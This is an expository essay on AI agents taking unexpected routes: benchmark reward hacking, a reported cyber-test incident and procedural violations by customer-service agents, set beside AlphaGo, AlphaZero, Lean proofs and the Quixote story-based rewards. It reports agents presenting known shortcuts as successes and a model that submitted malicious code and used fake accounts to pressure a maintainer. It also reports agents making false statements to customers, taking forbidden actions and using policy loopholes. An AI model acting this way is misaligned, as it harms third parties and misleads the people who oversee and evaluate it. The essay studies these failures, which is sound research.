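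Both judges labeled 681 runs as hacking, and another model sorted what the agents wrote about their programs in those runs. In 291 of them (42.7%), the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method. Someone who read only the summary of one of these runs would have learned how the program worked, but would have had to recognize the problem themselves. In 113 runs (16.6%), the agent questioned whether the method was valid but submitted it anyway. In another 225, it discussed only general worries about overfitting.

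The validity rule changed these comments more than it changed the programs. Prasad and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs in which the agent hacked both with and without the rule. With the rule, the share of runs in which the agent presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share in which it openly called the method invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5%.

Preliminary trials on a different task suggested that explicitly forbidding obvious cheats can make a large difference. Agents had to improve a small language model's score on a benchmark, under rules that included not training on the test questions. They cheated in none of the four runs under the full rules, but in four of five runs without the rules against specific cheats. These samples are very small, and another result from the same preliminary work did not carry over to BaitBench. Cheating disappeared in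 three preliminary runs with an added instruction to keep a log of experiments, so the researchers tried a stronger version in BaitBench, where agents also had to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the hacking rate was 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. In one exercise, an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the testers expected it to attack only that network. AISI (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack on a target through software it relies on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer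 into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and AISI says it caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and that the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. Some other models did so too. AISI's technical report, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two challenges.

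Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. The incident therefore partly involves an unstated expectation, like the loan desk example. But few people would think they had to tell someone taking a security test not to deceive strangers.

The model may have thought the strangers were part of the exercise. In its first account, in August, AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rerunning the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm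 real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

An honest mistake about who was real therefore doesn't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that invalid justifications could make agents harder to monitor, because anyone reading their reasoning would find an innocent-looking explanation. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

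Newer models behaved better in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being tested. If the newer models behaved better mainly because they recognized a test, they might not do so in ordinary use.

Since the attack failed, it was not a reward-optimal plan for the exercise. A single incident also can't show which rewards in training, if any, made such a plan more likely.

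### Correct results, broken procedures

Fake accounts are hard to overlook once someone reads the transcript, but smaller departures easily go unnoticed when a benchmark checks only the result. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or an online shop while another language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow, but its score depends mainly on whether the database ends in the right state.

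Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had three models attempt each task four times and then used GPT-5 to examine the transcripts. A successful run had to pass six further checks:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- Its statements about prices, flights and other data were accurate.
- It did what it said it had done.
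- It respected the customer's wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

They call a run that reaches the correct state but fails at least one of these checks a corrupt success.

| Model and task | Successful runs | Successful runs that passed every check | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
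| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The extra checks can change which model looks better. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but it fell well behind once corrupt successes no longer counted. All three models were inconsistent, and none completed more than 24% of the tasks in either domain on all four attempts without a violation.

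Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) reached a similar result in *Willful Disobedience*. They used AgentPex, a tool that uses language models to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check transcripts against them, on 424 transcripts from τ²-bench, a related benchmark that also covers telecom support. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet transcripts with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. The three models tested are old, and the researchers selected the transcripts partly to balance successes and failures, so the percentage may not hold for the benchmark as a whole.

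### Mistakes, false statements and skipped steps

Many of the violations did not raise the score, so these figures should not be read as rates of reward hacking. In one of Cao and colleagues' airline cases, Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that a flight left at 5:00 PM when the system showed 11:00 PM, an error that could have left the customer waiting at the airport for six hours. The agent booked the correct flight and received full marks, and it would have received the same marks if it had given the right time.

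In the same conversation, the customer asked for the refund to go to a travel certificate. The system rejected the certificate, and the agent switched to a gift card without asking the customer. This is much closer to the library robot's shortcut, because asking would have taken another exchange and the database check didn't require it.

False or unsupported statements about policy or data made up about 35% of the violations in GPT-5's corrupt airline successes, 65% in Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 55% in Mistral-Large-3's. Mistral-Large-3, for example, quoted a total of $282 when the figures it had retrieved implied $542. GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member and found that she was a regular one. It then transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member, which could have led the colleague to give her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

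Actions that the policy didn't allow made up between 24% and 35% of the violations. These included offering a $100 certificate to an ineligible customer, a poor decision that saves no effort. GPT-5 also tended to agree to do something and then not do it.

The violations that AgentPex found in the Claude transcripts were mostly milder. In 449 of 723 instances, Claude wrote to the customer and used a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. In 11 others, it did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. In one of these, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507, so the shortcut didn't harm the customer. The most worrying omission came from o4-mini, which changed customers' accounts seven times without first verifying the customers' identities. Like registering a loan, an identity check protects other people and usually makes no difference to the result.

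AgentPex also has a language model predict how an agent should carry out each task, and it flags departures from that plan. In one case, Claude cancelled the right two bookings but received a lower mark because it didn't look them up again afterwards. Checking would have been sensible, since a cancellation can fail without warning. But Claude was marked down for departing from what another model expected, which is more like a low explicability score than a broken rule.

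A reward that checks only the final database penalizes none of these problems, but they need different fixes. A more accurate model would make fewer false statements, while an agent that skips steps because nobody checks them might skip more of them as it becomes more capable.

### When the benchmark is wrong

Some of the apparent failures came from flaws in τ-bench. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asks to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The task's designers expected the agent to refuse, so any change to the database counts as a failure. GPT-5 refused to cancel or change the ticket, but it offered to book her a new flight, which the policy permits. It found suitable flights, quoted $186, and asked her to confirm.

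The customer agreed to the booking, but the model playing the customer ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking and received full marks. It would have scored 0 if it had made the booking, although the task's written criteria forbid only cancelling or changing the original ticket. Cao and colleagues describe a second such case, in which a widower agreed to a $771 booking that the agent never made.

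Training on this reward would teach an agent not to offer the new flight, because the designers based the check on the plan they expected and left out a legitimate alternative. Unexpected plans can be improvements, and a check that accepts only anticipated outcomes will penalize them along with the shortcuts.

GPT-5 also wrongly transferred the customer to a human in that conversation, after she had said that she didn't want this under any circumstances. The automatic judge flagged both the transfer and the missing booking, but only the transfer was GPT-5's fault. Even a correctly labeled corrupt success can therefore include a violation that the agent didn't commit.

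### How well people checked the model judges

All three of these studies relied on language models to read transcripts, and each compared some of the judgments with human ones.

| Study | Judge | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 31 runs, chosen mainly because they were difficult | Each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 clear cases |
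| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5 | 150 randomly chosen assessments | 89.3% confirmed |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5 | All 131 airline runs that the judge called corrupt | 94% to 95% confirmed, depending on the model |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 15 telecom assessments, 13 of which reported a violation | None of the 13 was a false alarm |

The 76% agreement in BaitBench is probably too low, because the researchers concentrated on cases where the two judges disagreed. Across all runs, the judges gave the same answer 93.6% of the time. A third model, from a different family than any of the tested agents, labeled 59.5% of the runs as hacking, close to the original 57.1%. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since models can make the same mistakes.

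On BaitBench's two tasks with a numerical target, the median increase in error from the public test to the held-out data was 1.005 for runs judged to be hacking and 0.012 for the rest. The judges saw these scores, so the comparison isn't independent of their verdicts, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to a judge's taste. The evidence is weakest for the coin-flip task, where one judge found hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. Leaving that task out raises the overall rate to 77.5%.

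In the procedure audits, people mostly checked violations that the judge had reported. These checks showed that most reported violations were real, but not how many the judge missed, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own transcripts and had the lowest rate of corrupt success. Checking only the runs it flagged can't show whether it missed more violations in its own transcripts than in those of other models.

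Cao and colleagues automatically checked reports of two further kinds of violation, unnecessary actions and harmful or forbidden ones. They counted a report as confirmed if the agent had done something outside the task's list of expected actions, which was true for about 90% of the reports. But the list has the same gaps as the benchmark. If GPT-5 had booked the new flight and the judge had called the booking forbidden, this check would have confirmed the judge's mistake.

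## When is the unexpected route the better one?

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, in five games of Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win the game.

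AlphaGo could estimate how unusual move 37 was because it had first learned from games between human experts. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains that AlphaGo used one neural network, the policy network, to narrow down the moves worth considering and another, the value network, to predict how likely a position was to lead to a win. Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* attributes this figure to AlphaGo's own calculation.

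AlphaGo estimated separately which moves a person would play and which would win. After learning from human games, it played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and this training made it more likely to play the moves that led to wins. A program trained only to copy people would almost never have played move 37.

Rarity didn't make AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game good. More than 300 other points on the board were empty, and a professional would have had good reason to avoid most of them. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, by Google's estimate, and it led to AlphaGo's only loss. Commentators couldn't tell from a move's strangeness alone whether it was brilliant or a blunder, but they could find out from the rest of the game.

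### What Go players learned

In some of its other innovations, AlphaGo left out standard moves. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes an early invasion of the corner that players had long considered unsuitable for the opening. The textbook sequence secures the corner but gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo invaded but omitted some of the usual exchanges, which left the corner slightly less secure but gave the opponent less influence. At least one professional soon tried this in an official game.

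Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for a wider effect in 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They considered only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, a superhuman program called KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns and chose its own best move. The quality of the human move was then

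100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

Move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. The researchers identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before, and compared the quality of these novel moves with that of all other moves. The table shows their estimates in percentage points, relative to non-novel moves played before superhuman programs arrived.

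| | Before superhuman programs | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, the move that broke with precedent was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, it was only 0.09 points worse. Following the script had been good advice for professionals, but it mattered much less once they had a better way to find and test alternatives.

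Shin and colleagues found evidence that players did not improve just by memorizing the programs' moves. Move quality rose even among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position that nobody can have memorized.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, and KataGo may be biased towards the style of play that such programs made popular. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, cites stronger causal evidence from a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

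People's expectations have also changed, and a surprising move can become part of the script within a few years. *Hybrid social learning* describes a study that replayed 300 years of human Go games and found that players' choices have matched those of an AlphaGo-like program much more often since 2017.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract new ideas directly from AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess without any human games. They represented each idea, or concept, as a vector v in the network's internal activations. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines it had considered, and looked for the simplest v that satisfied

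v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and weaker lines. (They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.) Most of the resulting vectors were of no use for teaching. The researchers kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then removed a further 27.1% of the remainder because these did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

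Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
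| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakens the defense of Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work; without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. Moving to g5 first looks wasteful to anyone expecting the most direct route, but the grandmaster called the move clever after seeing AlphaZero's calculations.

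Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. It had only four participants, who solved different puzzles before and after the training, so some of the improvement could be due to chance or to easier puzzles. The training may also have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, and the study had no comparison group to rule this out. Their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, adds that after the training, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another one, so even experts who see the unfamiliar route may not take it.

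### The airline upgrade

The rules of Go and chess define exactly what is allowed and who has won. Customer service has no such rules, and in November 2025 an AI model found a route there that its developer described in two ways.

In one τ²-bench task, a distressed customer wants to move a basic economy booking to two days later. The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark's expected response is a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* recounts that the model found another option in the policy, which lets any passenger change cabin, including in basic economy, and lets passengers in other cabins change their flights. The model proposed upgrading the cabin first, for an extra charge, and then moving the flights. The benchmark marked this as a failure.

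The announcement calls the solution insightful and legitimate, but adds that clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Anthropic's system card for the model, a technical report published with the release, is more critical and describes the upgrade as a loophole that leads to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". It reports another loophole, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. The model's written reasoning referred to customers' distress, and Anthropic thinks empathy drove the behavior.

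There is a good case for the favorable reading, because airlines charge more for tickets that passengers can change, and this customer would pay for one. If the rule exists to make people pay for flexibility, the upgrade respects it. But according to the system card, the model could also downgrade the ticket afterwards. If the airline then refunded the fare difference, the customer would have changed a basic economy flight at no extra charge, and the rule would have no effect. Adding the downgrade makes what could be a fair sale look much more like a trick.

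The model lost marks for the upgrade, so it wasn't exploiting the benchmark's reward. Any loophole was in the airline's policy, and Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that the policy's text is ambiguous on this point. In Cao's audit, seven of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks had more than one defensible answer, including two that depended on upgrading and then changing flights. The three models averaged 37% success on those seven tasks and 51% on the others. GPT-5 had the highest success rate on the unambiguous tasks, 64.5%, but also the largest drop on the ambiguous ones, to 32.1%.

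The benchmark's maintainers revised all seven tasks in a later version, τ³-bench, but did not change the policy. They allowed the workaround in one of the two upgrade tasks and disallowed it in the other. Cao recommends adding a clarifying sentence to the policy, which would also cover future tasks.

Anthropic's own airline test suggests that Opus 4.5 was trying to stay within the rules as it understood them. When the policy included an explicit statement that its purpose was to prevent every path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. In BaitBench, by contrast, a rule against invalid shortcuts reduced hacking only a little, though the tasks and models were different.

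Software can also settle such questions. Cao found two ambiguities in the benchmark's retail policy, but neither affected any task, because the shop's system blocks further changes once an agent has modified an order. The airline's system, by contrast, leaves the agent to enforce some eligibility rules.

### Proofs that a computer can check

An unfamiliar route causes the least trouble in mathematics, when a computer can check the result. Mathematicians can use the programming language Lean to write a proof in enough detail for a computer to verify that every step follows from the axioms. Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that a team at DeepMind used an AI system, AlphaProof Nexus, to settle nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and write the proofs in Lean.

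An unexpected route can be very ugly and still succeed. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes how Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used a model called Sol to formalize a counterexample to one of Erdős's conjectures. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. The post calls some of the code "horrible", but the proof was complete and assumed nothing beyond the axioms.

The quality of the code doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether the conjecture is false. Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow, so a shortcut that skips necessary reasoning can't succeed. A strange intermediate result also doesn't affect anyone, unlike a strange intermediate action in a library.

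Even here, the check has limits. Somebody has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, since a valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass. Mathematicians usually also want to know why a result is true. Defector's *What gets left out of math's new era* recalls that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof divided mathematicians decades ago, partly over whether a proof that people can't verify counts as a proof. Lean also doesn't check how the agent obtained the proof, so the proof would pass even if the agent had broken into a colleague's computer to steal the key idea.

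### A criterion for unexpected routes

These cases suggest that an unexpected route is acceptable to the extent that the check for success covers what people care about, including effects along the way.

| Route | What the check covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Winning under the rules of Go | Very little, because a stone affects nobody outside the game |
| A million-line Lean proof | Every step from the axioms to the formal statement | Whether people can understand it, and how the agent obtained it |
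| Upgrading and then changing the flights | Whether the bookings end up as they would after a refusal | Whether the airline would be happy to make the sale |
| Leaving the library without registering the loan | Delivery of the book | The library's records and the next reader |

The criterion explains why the same kind of surprise is welcome in Go and worrying in a library. But it gives the wrong answer if the library robot finds a copy of the book on the returns trolley and has it issued there. This route is clearly better than the expected one, even though a reward for delivery alone leaves out just as much here as it does when the robot walks out without registering the loan.

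The criterion therefore needs a small correction. Coverage determines how far people can accept a route just because it passed the check, not whether the route is good. When the check covers nearly everything, a pass is enough, so people can credit AlphaGo with the win without understanding move 37. But if the check covers only whether the robot delivered the book, someone has to look at how the robot got it, and they may well approve of the route.

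Failed checks call for the same caution. The airline test accepted only a refusal, so an agent that found a legitimate sale would get the same failing score as one that broke the policy. τ-bench had the same fault in the case where GPT-5 offered a new flight.

Coverage is also hard to express as a percentage. A check that covers nine of the ten things people care about may still be dangerous to rely on if the agent can do great harm to the tenth. A Go program has almost no way to do harm, while an agent with access to bookings, money or the internet has many.

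The criterion also doesn't settle whose concerns count. The customer wants to fly two days later, and the airline may want to keep its cheapest tickets inflexible. A check written by either could leave out the other's interests. Here the agent works for the airline, which is entitled to set the terms of its own tickets, so the airline should be able to rule out the loophole by saying so. Until it does, the agent could tell the customer about the upgrade and ask a supervisor before selling it.

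### Learning what matters afterwards

A serious objection is that people often discover what they care about only after they see the route. Nobody commissioning a security test would think to list fake accounts among the things to avoid, and the person who sent the robot to the library may never have considered readers who leave books on tables. If any list of concerns is incomplete, nobody can know in advance how many of their concerns a check covers, and the criterion seems useless just when people need it.

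Some of this learning is about methods rather than goals. Go players have a saying that stones on the second line bring only defeat, but DeepMind describes a game in which AlphaGo played six stones there and won. Players who changed their minds about the second line still wanted to win, so the check already covered their goal. By contrast, people who discover that a robot has taken a book from someone who was reading it learn of a concern that the check left out.

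Nobody can list every concern in advance, so people can only estimate how many a check covers. In a closed setting such as Go or a formal proof, they have good reason to think that coverage is high. In an open one, they should assume that the check has gaps and limit the harm that the first surprises can do. The robot can start with a few errands in one library, keep a record of its route, and ask before doing anything that can't be undone. If it takes a reader's book, the librarian can return the book and add a rule. This approach would not work for an agent whose first unexpected route could do lasting damage, so that agent needs tighter limits on what it can do, whatever its test scores.

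Reviewing routes afterwards takes effort and skill. World-class grandmasters could appreciate AlphaZero's plans when they saw the calculations, but they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. Reviewers also need an accurate account of what happened, and they may not get one when agents present known shortcuts as successes.

Reviewers also have to decide whether they have found a mistake in the check or a new requirement. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) draws this distinction for benchmarks. If the answer key was wrong but the task is unchanged, evaluators can rescore the old responses. If they add a missing rule or a new objective, they need new responses, because the agent didn't have that information when it decided. Suppose a library marks the trolley errand as a failure because its checker looked for the book's usual shelf. The library can correct the checker and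 change the score to a pass. If it instead decides that robots must leave the trolley alone until staff have sorted it, the old errand is little evidence of whether the robot would obey, so the library has to add the rule and send the robot out again.

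## Can a collection of stories teach the expected route?

A designer could ask many people in advance how a library errand usually goes and build the reward from their answers, rather than adding a rule only after a robot has taken somebody's book. In 2016, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented a similar system called Quixote, which turns a collection of short stories about one activity into a reward for reinforcement learning.

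In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) hypothesize that an AI able to understand stories can learn a culture's tacit values. Their experiments tested the narrower question of whether an agent rewarded for following stories will behave as the stories describe.

### From stories to a trajectory tree

Most stories are a poor source of ordinary steps. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, points out that a news report about a bank robbery describes what made that robbery unusual, so a program that learned from such reports would miss what bank robberies have in common. Quixote therefore uses stories that people write on request. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2013), in *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, had already developed a way to collect and organize such stories for a program that invents its own.

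Li and Riedl (2015), in *Scheherazade*, summarize the method. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, write a typical account of the activity, with one verb per sentence and no pronouns. The software then processes the accounts in three steps:

1. It groups sentences that mean roughly the same thing, such as "Ann takes the book to the desk" and "Ann brings the book to the counter". Each group becomes an event. Quixote discards sentences that fit no group.
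2. For each pair of events, it counts which one comes first more often. It records an ordering if the difference is statistically significant and the ordering doesn't create a circle.
3. It looks for events that belong to different ways of doing the same thing, such as finding the book on the shelf and asking a librarian to fetch it, and marks them as alternatives that can't occur in the same story.

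The result is a plot graph, which consists of the events, the required orderings and the pairs of events that exclude each other. Some events may be optional. Any sequence that respects these constraints counts as a legitimate story, whether or not anybody told it. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) started with 60 stories about a bank robbery and got about 350,000 sequences, most of which were small variations in the order of events.

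Quixote then arranges the sequences in a trajectory tree. Suppose a very small collection contains only three stories:

- Enter, find the book, register the loan, leave.
- Enter, ask a librarian for the book, register the loan, leave.
- Enter, find the book, register the loan, read a magazine, leave.

The software adds the stories one at a time. It follows the existing branches as long as the new story matches them and starts a new branch where the story differs. All three stories share the first node, "enter". The tree then splits into "find the book" and "ask a librarian", and the first of these branches splits again after the loan. The 13 events in the stories produce nine nodes. "Leave" appears on three of them because each node represents everything that has happened up to that point.

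The robot's state includes its place in the tree, like the stage of a reward machine, so the reward can enforce an order without creating loops. This makes the learning problem larger, because the number of states grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

### From the tree to a reward

People who write the stories know nothing about the simulated world in which the agent will act, so somebody or something has to work out which actions correspond to which events. In Robbery World, a simulated bank, Quixote can do this automatically. Each available action has a short label in plain English. A program called word2vec represents every word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Quixote adds up the vectors in each sentence and each label, and calculates

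sim(E, A) = (1/n) Σ cos(e, A)

where E is an event made up of n sentences, e is the vector for one of those sentences, A is the vector for the action's label, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the average is above a chosen threshold, the action counts as a way to carry out the event. Quixote removes any event that matches no action.

An action that moves the agent to the next node of the tree earns a positive reward, and every other action earns -1. There is no standard way to choose the size of the positive reward. In Robbery World, Harrison and Riedl used 2 times the similarity between the action and the event. In a second world, they used 10 times the event's importance, which they defined as the share of stories that include it.

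With a base reward of 10, the rewards derived from the three library stories are 10 for registering the loan, 6.67 for finding the book, and 3.33 for reading a magazine. If every event takes a single action, the plain story has a return of 36.67, the story with the librarian 33.33, and the story with the magazine 40. The robot will therefore stop to read a magazine unless the detour takes more than three extra steps, even though only one of the three storytellers mentioned it.

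This is partly by design. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, say that the stories define a space of acceptable behavior, within which the agent can choose whatever suits its environment. But rewarding each event favors eventful stories over typical ones. The importance weights also depend on how often people mention a step, which was a poor guide in the lists from Bower's students. A step so obvious that few people mention it would get a small reward.

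The agent learns through Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Harrison and Riedl set α to 0.5, which moves the estimate halfway toward the value computed from the latest step. At first, the agent picks a random action 80% of the time, and this share slowly falls during training.

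Q-learning also fills in the details that the stories leave out. "Go to the desk" is one event in a story but may take dozens of movements. Between events, the agent is an ordinary reward maximizer that loses 1 per step, so it learns the quickest series of movements.

### Robbery World

Harrison and Riedl chose a bank robbery because the way people expect one to go differs sharply from what an agent would do. Robbery World has three characters (John the robber, Sally the teller and the police) and two locations, inside and outside the bank. The 97 possible actions include handing over an object, showing or firing a gun, opening the cash register, pressing the alarm and making an arrest. A single policy chooses the actions of all the characters, one action at a time. The scenario ends when John leaves with the money, is arrested or dies.

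The researchers first trained the agent without any stories, using two simple rewards. One was for reaching any ending. With this reward, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he had taken anything. The agent also controls the police, so it could finish very quickly by having them arrest him.

The other reward required John to leave the bank with the money. John walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and walked out. Sally was in the bank, but he did not need to interact with her. In every story people told, however, he interacted with Sally or the police.

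The guided runs used stories in which workers described how they thought a bank robbery would take place. In one typical story, John enters the bank, approaches Sally, shows her his gun and demands the money. She hands it over, he leaves, she calls the police, and John is caught and convicted. Harrison and Riedl matched story events to actions by hand for one agent and automatically, at different thresholds, for three more. They trained each agent for 500,000 episodes.

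| How events matched actions | Sequences left | Nodes in the tree | The agent's robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Not reported | Not reported | Follows a sequence from the collection |
| Automatically, threshold 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Follows a sequence, but the police never appear |
| Automatically, threshold 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much like the hand-matched one |
| Automatically, threshold 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John keeps showing Sally the gun |

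A high threshold loses events. At 0.8, none of the police's actions matched the events that involved them, so Quixote deleted those events, leaving only three short sequences. At 0.7, it found no match for two events, Sally taking the money out of the register and the police arriving, but the agent still performed both. It needed them to reach later events that did earn a reward, because Sally can't hand over the money until she takes it out of the register, and the police can't arrest John until they arrive.

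A low threshold can produce false matches. For example, no action in Robbery World corresponds to the event "John sees Sally", but at 0.6 the software accepts any action whose label is similar enough. Many events ended up matched to John showing Sally the gun. Each match was worth at least 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so John could show the gun, move to the next node, show it again and collect another 1.2. An event that required an unrewarded action first would earn only 0.2 over two steps at the same similarity. John can still repeat the action once for every event it matches, although the tree prevents him from repeating it forever.

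Harrison and Riedl called a policy consistent if its best sequence of actions corresponded to one of the sequences used in training. All four guided policies passed, including the one at 0.6, which they say most people would probably find unnatural. The test is too easy because at 0.8 it compares the agent with a collection that no longer includes the police, and at 0.6 it relies on the same bad matches as the reward. An agent that does well under the reward will therefore tend to pass even if it does nothing a storyteller would recognize.

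### Pharmacy World

In the other test world, the agent has to bring home medicine. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in another paper titled *Learning from Stories*, used a grid with a house, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. The strong drug is preferred but requires money and a prescription, while the weak drug requires only money. To get a prescription, the agent must be examined at the clinic or the doctor's office, and each examination fails a quarter of the time. The agent can also steal what it needs. An agent rewarded only for bringing home the strong drug would tend to steal, because stealing takes the fewest actions.

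The researchers wrote the plot graph themselves. It generated 213 stories, which gave a tree of 827 nodes, and they matched the events to actions by hand. This removed the difficulties seen in Robbery World, so the test shows how well the method works when every step before training goes right.

After 200,000 training episodes, the agent paid for its medicine. It went to the clinic for a prescription, to the bank for money and to the pharmacy for the strong drug. If the examination at the clinic failed, it still went to the bank next and then tried the doctor's office. If that failed too, it bought the weak drug. The stories included all of these routes. If the two examinations are independent, the agent gets its prescription at the clinic 75% of the time, gets it from the doctor another 19% of the time, and buys the weak drug the remaining 6%.

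Harrison and colleagues then recruited 83 people to watch replays online. Each comparison showed the Quixote agent and one of two other agents, and participants chose the more humanlike one or called them equal. The baseline agent had been rewarded only for returning home with either drug. The researchers wrote the human-derived agent by hand to do what at least two of three human players had done in the same situation.

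| Rival | Examinations | Quixote more humanlike | Rival more humanlike | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | First succeeds | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Baseline | First fails | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Baseline | Both fail | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| Human-derived | First succeeds | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Human-derived | First fails | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Human-derived | Both fail | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Participants preferred Quixote to the baseline in 74 of 108 comparisons and preferred the baseline in 20. The significance tests are less informative than these counts because they test only whether the answers departed from an even three-way split. They also treat the comparisons as independent, although each person made 2.4 on average. But neither problem is likely to explain a margin this wide.

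In the fourth row, where the first examination succeeded, Quixote and the human-derived agent behaved identically, yet 12 of 33 answers named one of them as more humanlike. About a third of these judgments were therefore noise, so small differences elsewhere in the table mean little.

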